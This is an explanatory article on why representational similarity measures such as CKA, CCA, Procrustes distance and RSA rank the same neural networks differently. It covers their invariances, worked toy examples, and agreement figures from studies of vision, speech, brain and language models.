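# Why measures of representational similarity rank the same neural networks differently

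## What does it mean to rank networks by similarity, and how do the main measures do it?

A representational similarity measure takes the internal activity of two neural networks on the same inputs and returns one number for how alike that activity is. Some of these measures come from classical statistics, others from neuroscience, where researchers compare recordings of brain activity with computer models. Machine learning researchers use the scores as evidence that separately trained networks organise their inputs in the same way, that a layer of one network corresponds to a layer of another, or that networks grow more alike as they get larger. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than thirty such measures. They often rank the same networks differently because of how each one turns activations into a score.

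### From a network to a matrix

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of units (or neurons). When the network processes an input, such as an image, every unit produces a number called its activation. Recording one layer's activations for $n$ inputs gives a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. This matrix is the network's representation at that layer.

A convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each image, which researchers flatten into one row of the matrix. A language model produces a list of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word). In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) average these lists to get one row per text. They also compare vision models with language models. Because the two cannot take the same input, row $i$ holds the activations for an image in one matrix and for that image's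 caption in the other.

Two matrices whose rows match still cannot be compared by subtracting one from the other. The networks may have different numbers of units, and even if the numbers are equal, the order of the units is arbitrary. Swapping two units of a trained network, together with the weights that lead into and out of them, leaves the network's function unchanged but swaps two columns of its representation. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, conclude that there is no reason to expect the raw distance between two such matrices to be meaningful. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, likewise note that a dimension of one network has no counterpart in a second network, so there is nothing to correlate it with.

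Sorting the columns would not be enough to match two networks' activations, because what a network computes does not determine which axes its activations lie along. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) explains why. If we multiply the activations $X$ by any invertible matrix $A$, and the next layer's weights $W$ by the inverse $A^{-1}$, the next layer still receives $XA \cdot A^{-1}W = XW$, although every column of $XA$ may now be a mixture of many old units.

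A usable measure must give the same score after certain changes to a representation, which are called the measure's invariances. Five changes matter here: reordering the units; rotating or reflecting all the inputs together in activation space (an orthogonal transformation); multiplying all activations by one positive constant; applying any invertible linear map, which can also stretch some directions and shrink others; and adding the same vector to every input's activations. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) stresses that each measure makes its own assumption about which of these changes are irrelevant.

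Harvey and colleagues sort the measures by how they handle the lack of correspondence between the two networks' units. Some measures fit a mapping between the units and score the difference that remains. Others work out how the inputs relate to one another within each network, then compare those relations across networks. This second approach doesn't require matching units, because both networks receive the same inputs.

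### The measures

In the formulas below, $X$ has $n$ rows and $p$ columns, $Y$ has $n$ rows and $q$ columns, and $p \le q$. Unless otherwise noted, each column has mean zero. The Frobenius norm $\lVert M\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$, and the nuclear norm $\lVert M\rVert_*$ is the sum of its singular values.

Linear CKA, or centred kernel alignment, starts from inner products between inputs. The matrix $K_X = XX^\top$ holds the inner product of every pair of rows of $X$, and $K_Y$ does the same for $Y$. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two matrices, if one reads each of them as a long vector:

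$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_XK_Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_X^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_Y^2)}}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. The right-hand form can be read as summing the squared inner products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other, so units don't need to be paired. CKA scores also depend on the implementation. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) reviewed the code of five research projects and needed twelve names to distinguish the variants of CKA they found, which differ in kernel, statistical estimator and final scaling. The variants gave widely different scores on the same pair of datasets.

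Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) belongs to the measures that fit a mapping. It finds the weighted sum of $X$'s units and the weighted sum of $Y$'s units that correlate most strongly across the inputs. That correlation is $\rho_1$. It then looks for the next best pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with the ones before, and so on until the narrower network has no directions left. Mean CCA is the plain average:

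$$\bar\rho_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i$$

Every direction counts equally in this average, including directions along which the activations barely vary. Two variants try to correct that. SVCCA first runs a principal component analysis on each representation, which orders its directions of variation by the variance they carry, keeps enough components to account for a fixed share of the variance (usually 99 per cent), and takes mean CCA on what is left. PWCCA keeps all directions but replaces the plain average by a weighted one:

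$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}}=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j\left|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle\right|$$

Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum of $X$'s units and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. $h_i$ gets a large weight if many of $X$'s units line up with it. Because the weights come only from $X$, PWCCA of $X$ with $Y$ differs from PWCCA of $Y$ with $X$.

Kornblith and colleagues show how close CKA and CCA are underneath. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the principal components of $X$ and $Y$, each as a unit-length vector over the inputs, and let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ be proportional to the variance they carry. The mean of the *squared* canonical correlations is then

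$$\frac1p\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2,$$

while linear CKA is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

CCA and CKA both add up the same overlaps between the principal components of two networks' representations. CKA also multiplies each overlap by the variances of the two components, so a few high-variance components can largely determine the score.

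Procrustes distance also fits a mapping, but a rigid one. Scale both centred representations to Frobenius norm 1, giving $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, then rotate or reflect one until it lies as close as possible to the other:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert \tilde XQ-\tilde Y\rVert_F$$

If the networks differ in width, one can append columns of zeros to the narrower one. Zero means a perfect fit. Normalised Bures similarity (NBS) comes from quantum information theory and looks quite different, since it takes the two matrices of inner products between inputs and involves no rotation at all:

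$$\mathrm{NBS}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}\big[(K_X^{1/2}K_YK_X^{1/2})^{1/2}\big]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_X)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_Y)}}=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F}$$

Harvey and colleagues proved that the normalized Bures similarity (NBS) is the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance, which is the angle that remains between two representations after the best rotation. The Procrustes distance $d$ therefore satisfies $d^2 = 2(1-\mathrm{NBS})$. Sorting pairs of networks from the smallest Procrustes distance to the largest gives the same order as sorting them from the highest NBS to the lowest, so the two can count as one measure for ranking.

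Representational similarity analysis (RSA) works with dissimilarities between inputs. For each network it fills an $n\times n$ matrix $D$ with the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs, and then correlates the two matrices over the entries above the diagonal:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_S\big(\{D^X_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{D^Y_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big)$$

Here $\rho_S$ is Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the dissimilarities. $D_{ij}$ is often correlation distance, which is one minus the Pearson correlation between rows $i$ and $j$. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses this distance on sentences. RSA also allows other distances and correlations. Khaous and Wisniewski use cosine distance, and *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) replaces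 Spearman's correlation with Kendall's.

Neighbour overlap (mKNN) discards most of what RSA keeps. For each input $i$ it lists the $k$ inputs nearest to it in $X$, a set $N^X_k(i)$, and the $k$ nearest in $Y$, and takes the share that the two lists have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues set $k=10$ and use about a thousand inputs. A score of 0.3 then means that, on average, three of an input's ten closest neighbours in one network are also among its ten closest in the other. The score does not depend on the order of those ten neighbours or on how the other 990 or so inputs are arranged among themselves.

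Linear predictivity is ordinary regression. It predicts each unit of $X$ from all the units of $Y$ and reports the share of variance that the prediction captures:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_B\lVert X-YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

This measure also depends on the direction of prediction, since a rich representation may predict a poor one well but not the other way round. Bo and colleagues use a variant that neuroscientists favour. It fits a regression with a penalty on large weights, scores it by the correlation between predicted and actual activations on inputs left out of the fit, and averages the scores over both directions.

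### What leaves each score unchanged

The table gives the invariances of each measure as defined above. "One side" means that the score stays the same only if the change is made to one particular network of the two. For PWCCA, this is the network that doesn't supply the weights, and for linear predictivity, it is the network used to predict the other.

| Measure | Reordering units | Rotation or reflection | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map | Common shift |
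|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | only if the retained subspace stays the same | yes |
| PWCCA | yes | one side | yes | one side | yes |
| Procrustes distance, NBS | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| RSA, correlation distance | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
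| Neighbour overlap, cosine similarity | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Linear predictivity ($R^2$) | yes | yes | yes | one side | yes |

Some entries differ from those in the corresponding table by Klabunde and colleagues. Klabunde and colleagues list Procrustes distance and NBS without centring, and Procrustes without rescaling, so their versions lack the invariances that those steps provide. They mark PWCCA as sensitive to the order of units, but its weights are sums over all the units of $X$, so reordering the units does not change them. They also list RSA as invariant to a common shift. This is true with Euclidean distance, but correlation distance is invariant only to a shift that adds the same amount to every unit, unless one centres the columns first.

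### Four conclusions from the same scores

A table of similarity scores can support quite different statements, and two measures may agree on one of them while they split on another.

The weakest kind of ranking only orders pairs of networks by similarity. For example, networks A and B may be more alike than A and C. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves this ranking unchanged.

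Matching layers between two networks requires a different table, with one network's layers as rows and the other's as columns. The highest entry in each row identifies the most similar layer. To test the measures themselves, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks of identical architecture from different random starting weights and checked whether each layer's most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth.

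A trend with model size relates similarity to the scale or competence of the networks. Huh and colleagues find that language models that predict text better tend to match vision models more closely. Plotting one point per pair of models requires reducing a table of layer-by-layer scores to a single number. Researchers usually take the maximum, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) document in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Such a trend compares scores across networks of different width and depth, which a ranking of equally sized networks does not have to do.

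Judging whether two networks are "similar" or "different" is the most demanding use of a measure, because it depends on the absolute level of the score. A pair with an NBS of 0.90 has a Procrustes distance of $\sqrt{2(1-0.90)}\approx 0.45$, which Bo and colleagues would report as 0.55 because they use one minus the distance. NBS and this second score always rank pairs identically, but a reader who calls everything above 0.8 similar would call this pair similar by the first and different by the second. Readers need a reference point, such as the score of unrelated networks, and the measures do not provide one. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, report that widely used measures disagree even on whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

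### How to compute ranking agreement

Ranking agreement puts a number on how far two measures order the same pairs alike. A toy case is enough to show the procedure. Three networks, A, B and C, have two units each and process four inputs:

| Input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| 2 | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (1, −3) |
| 3 | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) | (−1, 3) |
| 4 | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) | (−1, −3) |

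Network A has a strong unit that separates inputs 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, and a weak unit that separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. Network B has the same strong unit, but its weak unit separates 1 and 4 from 2 and 3. Network C separates the inputs in the same two ways as A, but with the strengths swapped.

The first step is to fill a model-by-model matrix under each measure. With rows and columns in the order A, B, C, the formulas for linear CKA and mean CCA give:

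$$S_{\mathrm{CKA}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.99&0.22\\0.99&1&0.11\\0.22&0.11&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad S_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.50&1.00\\0.50&1&0.50\\1.00&0.50&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal is always 1 and the lower half repeats the upper half, so three numbers describe each matrix, one for each of the pairs A–B, A–C and B–C. They are (0.99, 0.22, 0.11) under CKA and (0.50, 1.00, 0.50) under CCA. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) likewise treats its CKA scores as a vector with one entry per pair, which can also be displayed as a matrix. If a measure depends on the direction of comparison, one averages the two directions first.

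The second step is to correlate the two lists of scores. Their Pearson correlation is −0.40. Their Spearman correlation, which replaces scores with ranks and gives tied pairs their average rank, is 0. The CKA and CCA scores are both calculated correctly, but they differ in which pair is closest. Under CKA it is A–B, because the two networks share their dominant unit. Under CCA it is A–C, because an invertible linear map turns one into the other.

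Real comparisons use the same method with more models. Bo and colleagues correlate such matrices for 19 vision models, which makes 171 pairs. Huh and colleagues use Spearman's correlation on 78 vision models, or 3,003 pairs. Each model appears in 77 of these pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations, and a tiny p-value on such a correlation is weaker evidence than it seems.

Khaous and Wisniewski compute agreement differently, by scoring 27 representations of speech against one fixed reference, the acoustic arrangement of vowels. Each representation gets one score per measure, so the correlation between two measures covers 27 values. A high correlation shows that the measures rank models similarly by their distance from the reference, but they may still disagree about the distances between pairs of models. This is because two models can be equally far from the reference and still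 be far from each other.

### Why the order matters for universality

Much of this work, Bo and colleagues note, goes back to the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar phenomena arise across different networks. The evidence for it is usually a ranking. When Huh and colleagues argue that capable models converge on a shared representation, part of their case is that vision models which solve many tasks score higher with one another than weak models do. The level of the scores could hardly support that argument, because a similarity score has no natural unit. If a second measure ranks the same pairs differently, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the networks converge in whatever property the first measure responds to, whether that is dominant directions, near neighbours or linearly recoverable information. In the toy case, someone looking for the two networks that had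 "found the same representation" would pick A and B with one measure and A and C with the other.

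## How far do the measures agree when they rank the same networks?

Measures rarely disagree about real networks as completely as they did in the toy case, where the rankings from CKA and CCA had a correlation of zero. Two studies give the fullest figures. In one, which compared eight measures on 19 vision models, ranking agreement averaged 0.58. In the other, which compared three measures on 27 representations of speech, agreement was 0.94 or higher. Both figures depend heavily on which networks the study included, especially untrained ones, which can raise or lower agreement.

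### Nineteen vision models and eight measures

Bo and colleagues scored every pair of their 19 models with linear CKA, mean CCA, Procrustes, RSA, neighbour overlap, linear predictivity and two measures that match individual units. Semi-matching pairs each unit with the most strongly correlated unit in the other network. Soft matching also pairs units, but gives every unit in both networks equal weight.

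The models are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image, and transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information across them. Most were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Bo and colleagues also included untrained copies of four architectures, with random weights. They recorded activations mainly from the penultimate layer, the last one before the output, and repeated the comparison on 20 sets of images. Seventeen keep ImageNet's categories but alter the pictures, for example by turning them into sketches or silhouettes. The other three involve new tasks: recognising textures, flowers and faces.

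They also compared the networks' behavior. They trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and compared the classifiers' answers in nine ways, such as whether two classifiers got the same images wrong.

The model-by-model matrices from two representational measures correlate at 0.58 on average, and those from two behavioural measures at 0.85. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, two measures that correlate at 0.58 would disagree about which of two randomly chosen pairs of networks is more alike roughly 30 per cent of the time. The figure would be 18 per cent at a correlation of 0.85 and 50 per cent for two unrelated measures.

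The contrast between 0.58 and 0.85 probably overstates how much more the behavioural measures agree with each other than the representational measures do. Five of the nine behavioural measures start from the same lists of right and wrong answers. Two of these five, the Hamming distance and the agreement score, are perfectly correlated by construction. The agreement score is one minus twice the share of images on which exactly one of the two networks is right, which makes it a rescaling of the Hamming distance. The representational measures also share their input, but none is a rescaling of another.

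The eight measures fall into groups. Those that compare relations between inputs, such as RSA and CKA, give similar matrices. Linear predictivity and semi-matching, which find a match for each unit separately, form a second group. Procrustes and CCA also fit a mapping, but they fit all units together, and their results differ from those of the second group.

Changing the layer alters the matrices less than changing the measure does. Bo and colleagues sampled layers at 60, 70 and 80 per cent of each network's depth, using the 17 sets of altered images. A measure's matrix at one of these layers correlated on average at 0.86 with the same measure's matrix at the penultimate layer, whereas two different measures at the same depth correlated at 0.73. The 0.73 is hard to compare with the 0.58 in the main analysis, because the layer analysis omits three sets of images and includes neighbour overlap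 five times, with different values of $k$. Versions of one measure are likely to agree with each other.

### Which differences between networks each measure picks up

The measures disagree partly because they respond to different contrasts between networks. Bo and colleagues quantify how well a measure separates the two sides of a contrast with $d'$ (d-prime). For trained versus untrained networks, they take the average score of pairs in which both networks are trained, subtract the average score of pairs in which only one is, and divide by the typical spread of scores within the two groups. A $d'$ of zero means the measure gives both kinds of pair the same average score.

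Procrustes reaches a $d'$ of 3.73 on this test, against 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. Linear predictivity does badly because regression is so flexible that it can often predict an untrained network's activations well from a trained network's. The order changes when the task is to separate convolutional networks from transformers, and soft matching does best, with a $d'$ of 1.61. Transformer layers often differ in width from convolutional ones, which could have produced this result artificially, but cutting every network down to 768 randomly chosen units left the soft-matching matrix almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.997).

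Behaviour depends much more on training than on architecture. Even the weakest behavioural measure separates trained from untrained networks with a $d'$ of 1.68, while the best one separates the architectures with a $d'$ of only 0.61. It is therefore unsurprising that the representational measures which register training also correlate best with behaviour:

| Measure | Average correlation with behaviour |
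|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| Mean CCA | 0.22 |

These averages include the untrained networks, which behave very differently from the trained ones. A measure that only separated the two groups would still correlate fairly well with behaviour. The table is therefore weaker evidence of how well the measures track behavioural differences among trained networks, and it does not show whether behaviour is the right standard for judging them.

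*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* covers 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet, and sorts them into six families by architecture and training method. For each similarity measure, $d'$ describes how much higher the scores are for two models from the same family than for two from different families. RSA (3.95), linear CKA (3.91) and soft matching (3.59) separate the families best, followed by Procrustes (2.96) and linear predictivity (2.09). The two CCA variants, PWCCA (1.55) and SVCCA (1.02), come last.

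The measures also agree in a similar pattern. RSA, CKA and soft matching give closely related matrices. PWCCA and SVCCA correlate highly with each other but less with the rest, and Procrustes and linear predictivity agree moderately. The CCA family therefore differs from measures such as RSA and CKA even without untrained networks in the set. Procrustes, however, is excellent at separating trained from untrained networks but only middling at separating families. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because this study fits the rotation on some inputs and reports a correlation on others, while Bo and colleagues report a distance.

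### Twenty-seven representations of speech

Khaous and Wisniewski found much closer agreement when they ranked representations by how closely they matched the acoustic arrangement of vowels. They used recordings in 15 languages and placed each vowel on a plane by its first two formants, the lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which standard signal processing extracts from a recording.

The 27 representations include eight pre-trained speech and audio models, four neural codecs (networks that compress audio) and four descriptions of the sound that involve no learning, mostly spectral features. The controls are nine speech networks with random weights and a model trained only on images, which processes pictures of the sound. The image model counts twice because Khaous and Wisniewski ran it with two time steps.

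They ranked all of these by RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes. Then they removed the random networks and the image model, which left 16 representations. Finally, they looked at those 16 in English alone. The table gives the rank correlation between each pair of measures.

| Measures | All 27 | The 16 without controls | The same 16, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.856 |
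| RSA and Procrustes | 0.967 | 0.909 | 0.635 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.944 | 0.779 | 0.785 |

Agreement is lower in every row without the controls, although the estimates for 16 representations are imprecise. For example, the 95 per cent interval for RSA and CKA runs from 0.62 to 0.96. CKA changes the order of the 16 representations the most, moving a codec and a model pre-trained on music up the ranking and a speech model trained on transcriptions down.

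The measures still agree that pre-trained models recover the vowel arrangement better than spectral features do. To compare that advantage across measures, Khaous and Wisniewski express it as a share of the distance between a typical random network and perfect recovery. The advantage is 9.4 per cent under RSA, 8.7 per cent under CKA and 6.7 per cent under Procrustes.

They mainly argue that the choice of measure matters less than the choice of what to compare. They tested this on the 28 English vowel categories in their data by drawing random subsets and recomputing the gap between one pre-trained model and one spectral baseline. Two analysts who each drew five categories would report gaps that differ by 0.146 on average, although the gap itself is only about 0.055. The number of categories has almost no effect on the average gap, so the result depends on which vowels an analyst includes.

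The argument holds for the order of the models only when there are few categories. The comparison below uses the 16 representations without controls, in English.

| What changes | Rank correlation between the two orders |
|---|---|
| Which 20 categories | 0.921 |
| Which 14 categories | 0.838 |
| The measure, from RSA to Procrustes | 0.635 |
| Which 5 categories | 0.313 |

With 14 or 20 vowel categories, switching from RSA to Procrustes changes the models' order more than switching vowels does. With 20, this is partly because any two sets drawn from the 28 categories share at least 12. With five categories, the order varies greatly between draws, and a quarter of the comparisons between draws give a correlation below 0.06. Five categories yield only ten distances, so RSA can take few distinct values and several models may tie. This matters in practice because Spanish, Mandarin and Polish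 have vowel inventories of about that size.

### Why untrained networks change ranking agreement

Khaous and Wisniewski note that much of the agreement among all 27 representations comes from the distance between the trained models and the controls. Simple arithmetic shows how large that contribution can be. Suppose that two measures both place all 16 ordinary representations above all 11 controls. The Spearman correlation over the full set is then

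$$\rho_{27}=0.725+0.208\,\rho_{16}+0.067\,\rho_{11},$$

where $\rho_{16}$ and $\rho_{11}$ are the correlations within the two groups. The first number is the share of the variance in 27 ranks that lies between a top group of 16 and a bottom group of 11, and the other two are the shares that lie inside each group. If the measures ordered each group with no relation to one another, their overall agreement would still be about 0.73.

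The published figures fit this account. With the 0.868 for RSA and CKA, the formula gives 0.905 without any contribution from the controls' own order, and at most 0.973 with it. The observed figure is 0.969. A correlation of 0.97 over the full set can therefore coexist with real disagreement about the 16 representations a researcher might want to choose between. Very weak trained models would have the same effect as untrained ones if every measure ranked them at the bottom.

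Untrained networks do not always raise agreement, however. The effect depends on whether both measures separate them from the rest. For an ordinary (Pearson) correlation over two groups of scores,

$$r=\sqrt{b_Xb_Y}+\sqrt{(1-b_X)(1-b_Y)}\;r_w.$$

Here $b_X$ and $b_Y$ are the shares of each measure's variance that lie between the groups, and $r_w$ is the correlation inside each group. The formula assumes that both measures score the same group higher. If the groups have equal size and spread, $b=d'^2/(d'^2+4)$. Bo and colleagues report a $d'$ of 3.73 for Procrustes and 0.57 for CCA, which then give between-group shares of 0.78 and 0.08.

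Suppose that $r_w$, the correlation between two measures within each group, is 0.5. Two measures that both separate the groups as well as Procrustes does would have an overall correlation of 0.89. For Procrustes and CCA it would be only 0.47, slightly below their correlation within the groups. Even if they agreed perfectly within each group, their overall correlation could not exceed 0.70, because the gap between the groups is large under Procrustes and very small under CCA.

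This matters for the average of 0.58 in vision because at least four of the 19 networks are untrained, so at least 66 of the 171 pairs include an untrained network. Those pairs should raise the agreement among RSA, CKA and Procrustes and lower the agreement between any of these and CCA or linear predictivity, and the average combines both effects. Khaous and Wisniewski compared only RSA, CKA and Procrustes, the three measures that best separate trained from untrained networks in vision, so their choices of measures and models both made high agreement more likely.

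### Rankings against brain data

Neuroscientists rank networks by how closely they match brain recordings. As in the speech study, they score each network against a fixed target rather than comparing pairs of networks. The choice of measure affects the conclusions here too. Soni, Srivastava and colleagues state this result in the title of their 2024 paper, *Conclusions Drawn from Neural Network to Brain Alignment Depend Strongly on the Chosen Similarity Measure*, which is cited in the July 2026 version of *Contravariance Theory*.

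Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, analysed Brain-Score, a public benchmark that rates vision models by their match to primate brain activity and behaviour. For the 80 models with complete results on 69 tests, the average correlation between tests is only 0.198, and some correlations are negative. This figure does not isolate the effect of the similarity measure, because two tests may also differ in the brain area, the images or the task. Behavioural tests that use the same dataset agree especially well, which is another reason to be careful with the 0.85 for behaviour in Bo and colleagues' study.

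Averaging many tests into one score leaves the problem in place, because the ranking depends on how one averages. Brain-Score takes the mean of a neural score and a behavioural score. Ahlert and colleagues found that the two best models overall ranked 71st and 75th on the neural score. When they averaged each model's ranks instead of its scores, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.47.

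A cleaner test keeps the brain data fixed and changes the measure. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people who watched short videos. RSA and linear predictivity both ranked the same family of video models, V-JEPA 2, highest. Under linear predictivity, the best models matched a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every visual area. But under RSA, Höfling and colleagues saw no similar sign that models had reached that level.

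They also found that, for most brain areas, several quite different models score within the margin of error of the best one. The order among such models is partly noise, so two measures may rank them differently because of random variation in the scores, not because the measures capture different things. Ranking agreement will therefore tend to be low for closely matched models, even when both measures respond to the same property.

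Trends across models can also differ between measures. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* notes that Brain-Score results rise with a model's accuracy before levelling off. One study that used RSA found no significant benefit from larger models, and another found that more complex models matched brain activity less well. The contrast is only suggestive, because the first RSA study compared models with human similarity judgements rather than brain recordings.

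### Language models

The evidence on language models is less direct. In an early study from 2023, Klabunde and colleagues applied several measures to models working on commonsense questions and code, and noted that the scores are hard to interpret. Later researchers often use more than one measure, but they tend to test whether an average result stays the same across measures rather than whether the order of the models does.

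*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), for example, compares 14 language models on 800 problems, using linear CKA as the main measure, along with neighbour overlap and SVCCA. Its CKA values are averages over all 91 pairs of models. A second measure could also give a high average, or show the same difference between easy and hard problems, and still rank the 91 pairs quite differently.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* applies RSA, Procrustes and linear predictivity to 16 models and compares the models' similarity across types of sentence. By all three measures, and at every depth in the networks, the models are least alike on groups of sentences that share a grammatical form but differ in content. The measures disagree about the order of the other groups. For groups of sentences from the same context, RSA gives an average similarity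 of 0.46, close to the 0.48 for a broad sample, whereas Procrustes and linear predictivity both place these groups well below the broad sample.

Neither result can replace a correlation between two rankings of the same model pairs. The figures from vision and speech may not hold for language models.

### How much disagreement to expect

A correlation above 0.9 is realistic for RSA, CKA and Procrustes when the set includes networks that all three place far below the rest. For trained networks of similar quality, 0.6 to 0.9 is a better guess based on the speech results, though these come from a single study that ranked models against a reference. Again assuming normality, two measures reverse about one comparison in five at a rank correlation of 0.8, and more than one in four at 0.635. Adding CCA or linear predictivity lowers agreement further, and in vision the split between the CCA family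 and measures such as RSA and CKA persists when every network is trained. Claims that networks converge mostly concern trained networks, so high agreement in a set that includes untrained ones gives those claims little support.

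## Which disagreements follow from what each measure ignores?

In both vision studies, the CCA family ranked networks differently from RSA and CKA. Much of that split follows from how the measures are defined. Each measure is invariant to certain transformations of the activations, so it gives a perfect score to representations that differ only by those transformations. Khaous and Wisniewski describe the methodological debate over these measures as one about invariance. They explain that without an external criterion for a good similarity score, researchers can check a measure only against controls inside the comparison itself.

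### From strict to permissive

Klabunde and colleagues call two representations equivalent under a set of transformations if some transformation in the set turns one into the other. The right set depends on the data. The units of most networks have no agreed meaning, but in some word embeddings each axis runs between two opposites, such as "bright" and "dark". Rotating such an embedding mixes the axes and destroys their meaning, yet the original and rotated embeddings would be equivalent under a measure that ignores rotations.

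*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) orders three notions of similarity from strict to permissive. The strictest matches units one to one and ignores only their order. The next ignores every rotation and reflection, as Procrustes distance, NBS and linear CKA do. The loosest ignores every invertible linear map, as mean CCA does. Reordering units is a special case of rotating or reflecting, which is a special case of an invertible linear map. Two networks that differ only in the order of their units are therefore identical under all three notions, but only the loosest ignores a stretch along one direction.

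Mutual information is even more permissive, because it stays the same under any invertible transformation, linear or not. Kornblith and colleagues reject it as a similarity measure. In a network whose layers are all invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, so every pair of layers would get the same score.

### Two pairs in opposite orders

The toy networks A, B and C showed that CCA and CKA can pick different closest pairs. A second example shows where the other measures fall between them. Let $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ be three uncorrelated patterns of activation over the inputs, each with mean zero and length one. Network $X$ has two units, which carry $u_1$ with variance 9 and $u_2$ with variance 1:

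$$X=[\,3u_1,\;u_2\,],\qquad Y_1=[\,u_1,\;u_2\,],\qquad Y_2=[\,3u_1,\;u_3\,].$$

$Y_1$ has the same patterns as $X$ but gives them equal variance. $Y_2$ keeps the strong pattern unchanged and replaces the weak one with an unrelated pattern.

| Measure | $X$ and $Y_1$ | $X$ and $Y_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA, weights from $X$ | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Linear predictivity, $X$ from $Y$ | 1.00 | 0.90 |
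| NBS | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| Linear CKA | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Mean CCA puts $Y_1$ first because an invertible linear map turns $X$ into $Y_1$: it divides the first unit by three. For $Y_2$, one canonical correlation is 1 and the other is 0. CKA reverses the order:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y_1)=\frac{9\cdot1+1\cdot1}{\sqrt{9^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+1^2}}\approx0.78,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(X,Y_2)=\frac{9\cdot 9}{9^2+1^2}\approx0.99.$$

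Losing $u_2$ barely lowers CKA, while flattening the variances lowers it considerably. NBS gives the two pairs nearly equal scores, $4/\sqrt{20}$ for the first and $9/10$ for the second. NBS and CKA have the same invariances, so their scores differ because they weight high-variance directions differently.

All five rows are correct. Gröger and colleagues explain that CCA treats two representations as similar when they span the same linear subspace, as $X$ and $Y_1$ do, whereas CKA compares inner products between inputs. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that a measure's invariances implicitly fix the family of predictors through which it compares representations. An unrestricted linear classifier can get exactly the same information from $X$ and $Y_1$, but $Y_2$ preserves the large distances in $X$ much better than $Y_1$ does, which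 matters when searching for similar inputs by distance.

Williams and colleagues connect the permissive and the strict answer with a single setting, $\alpha$. Before fitting a rotation, they partly whiten each representation, which means that they move the variances of its directions towards equality. At $\alpha=1$ they leave the variances alone, and the cosine of the resulting distance is NBS. At $\alpha=0$ they equalise the variances fully, and the cosine is mean CCA. For the example, the two cosines are

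$$\frac{2+2\alpha}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{(1+2\alpha)^2+1}}\ \text{ for } Y_1,\qquad \frac{(1+2\alpha)^2}{(1+2\alpha)^2+1}\ \text{ for } Y_2.$$

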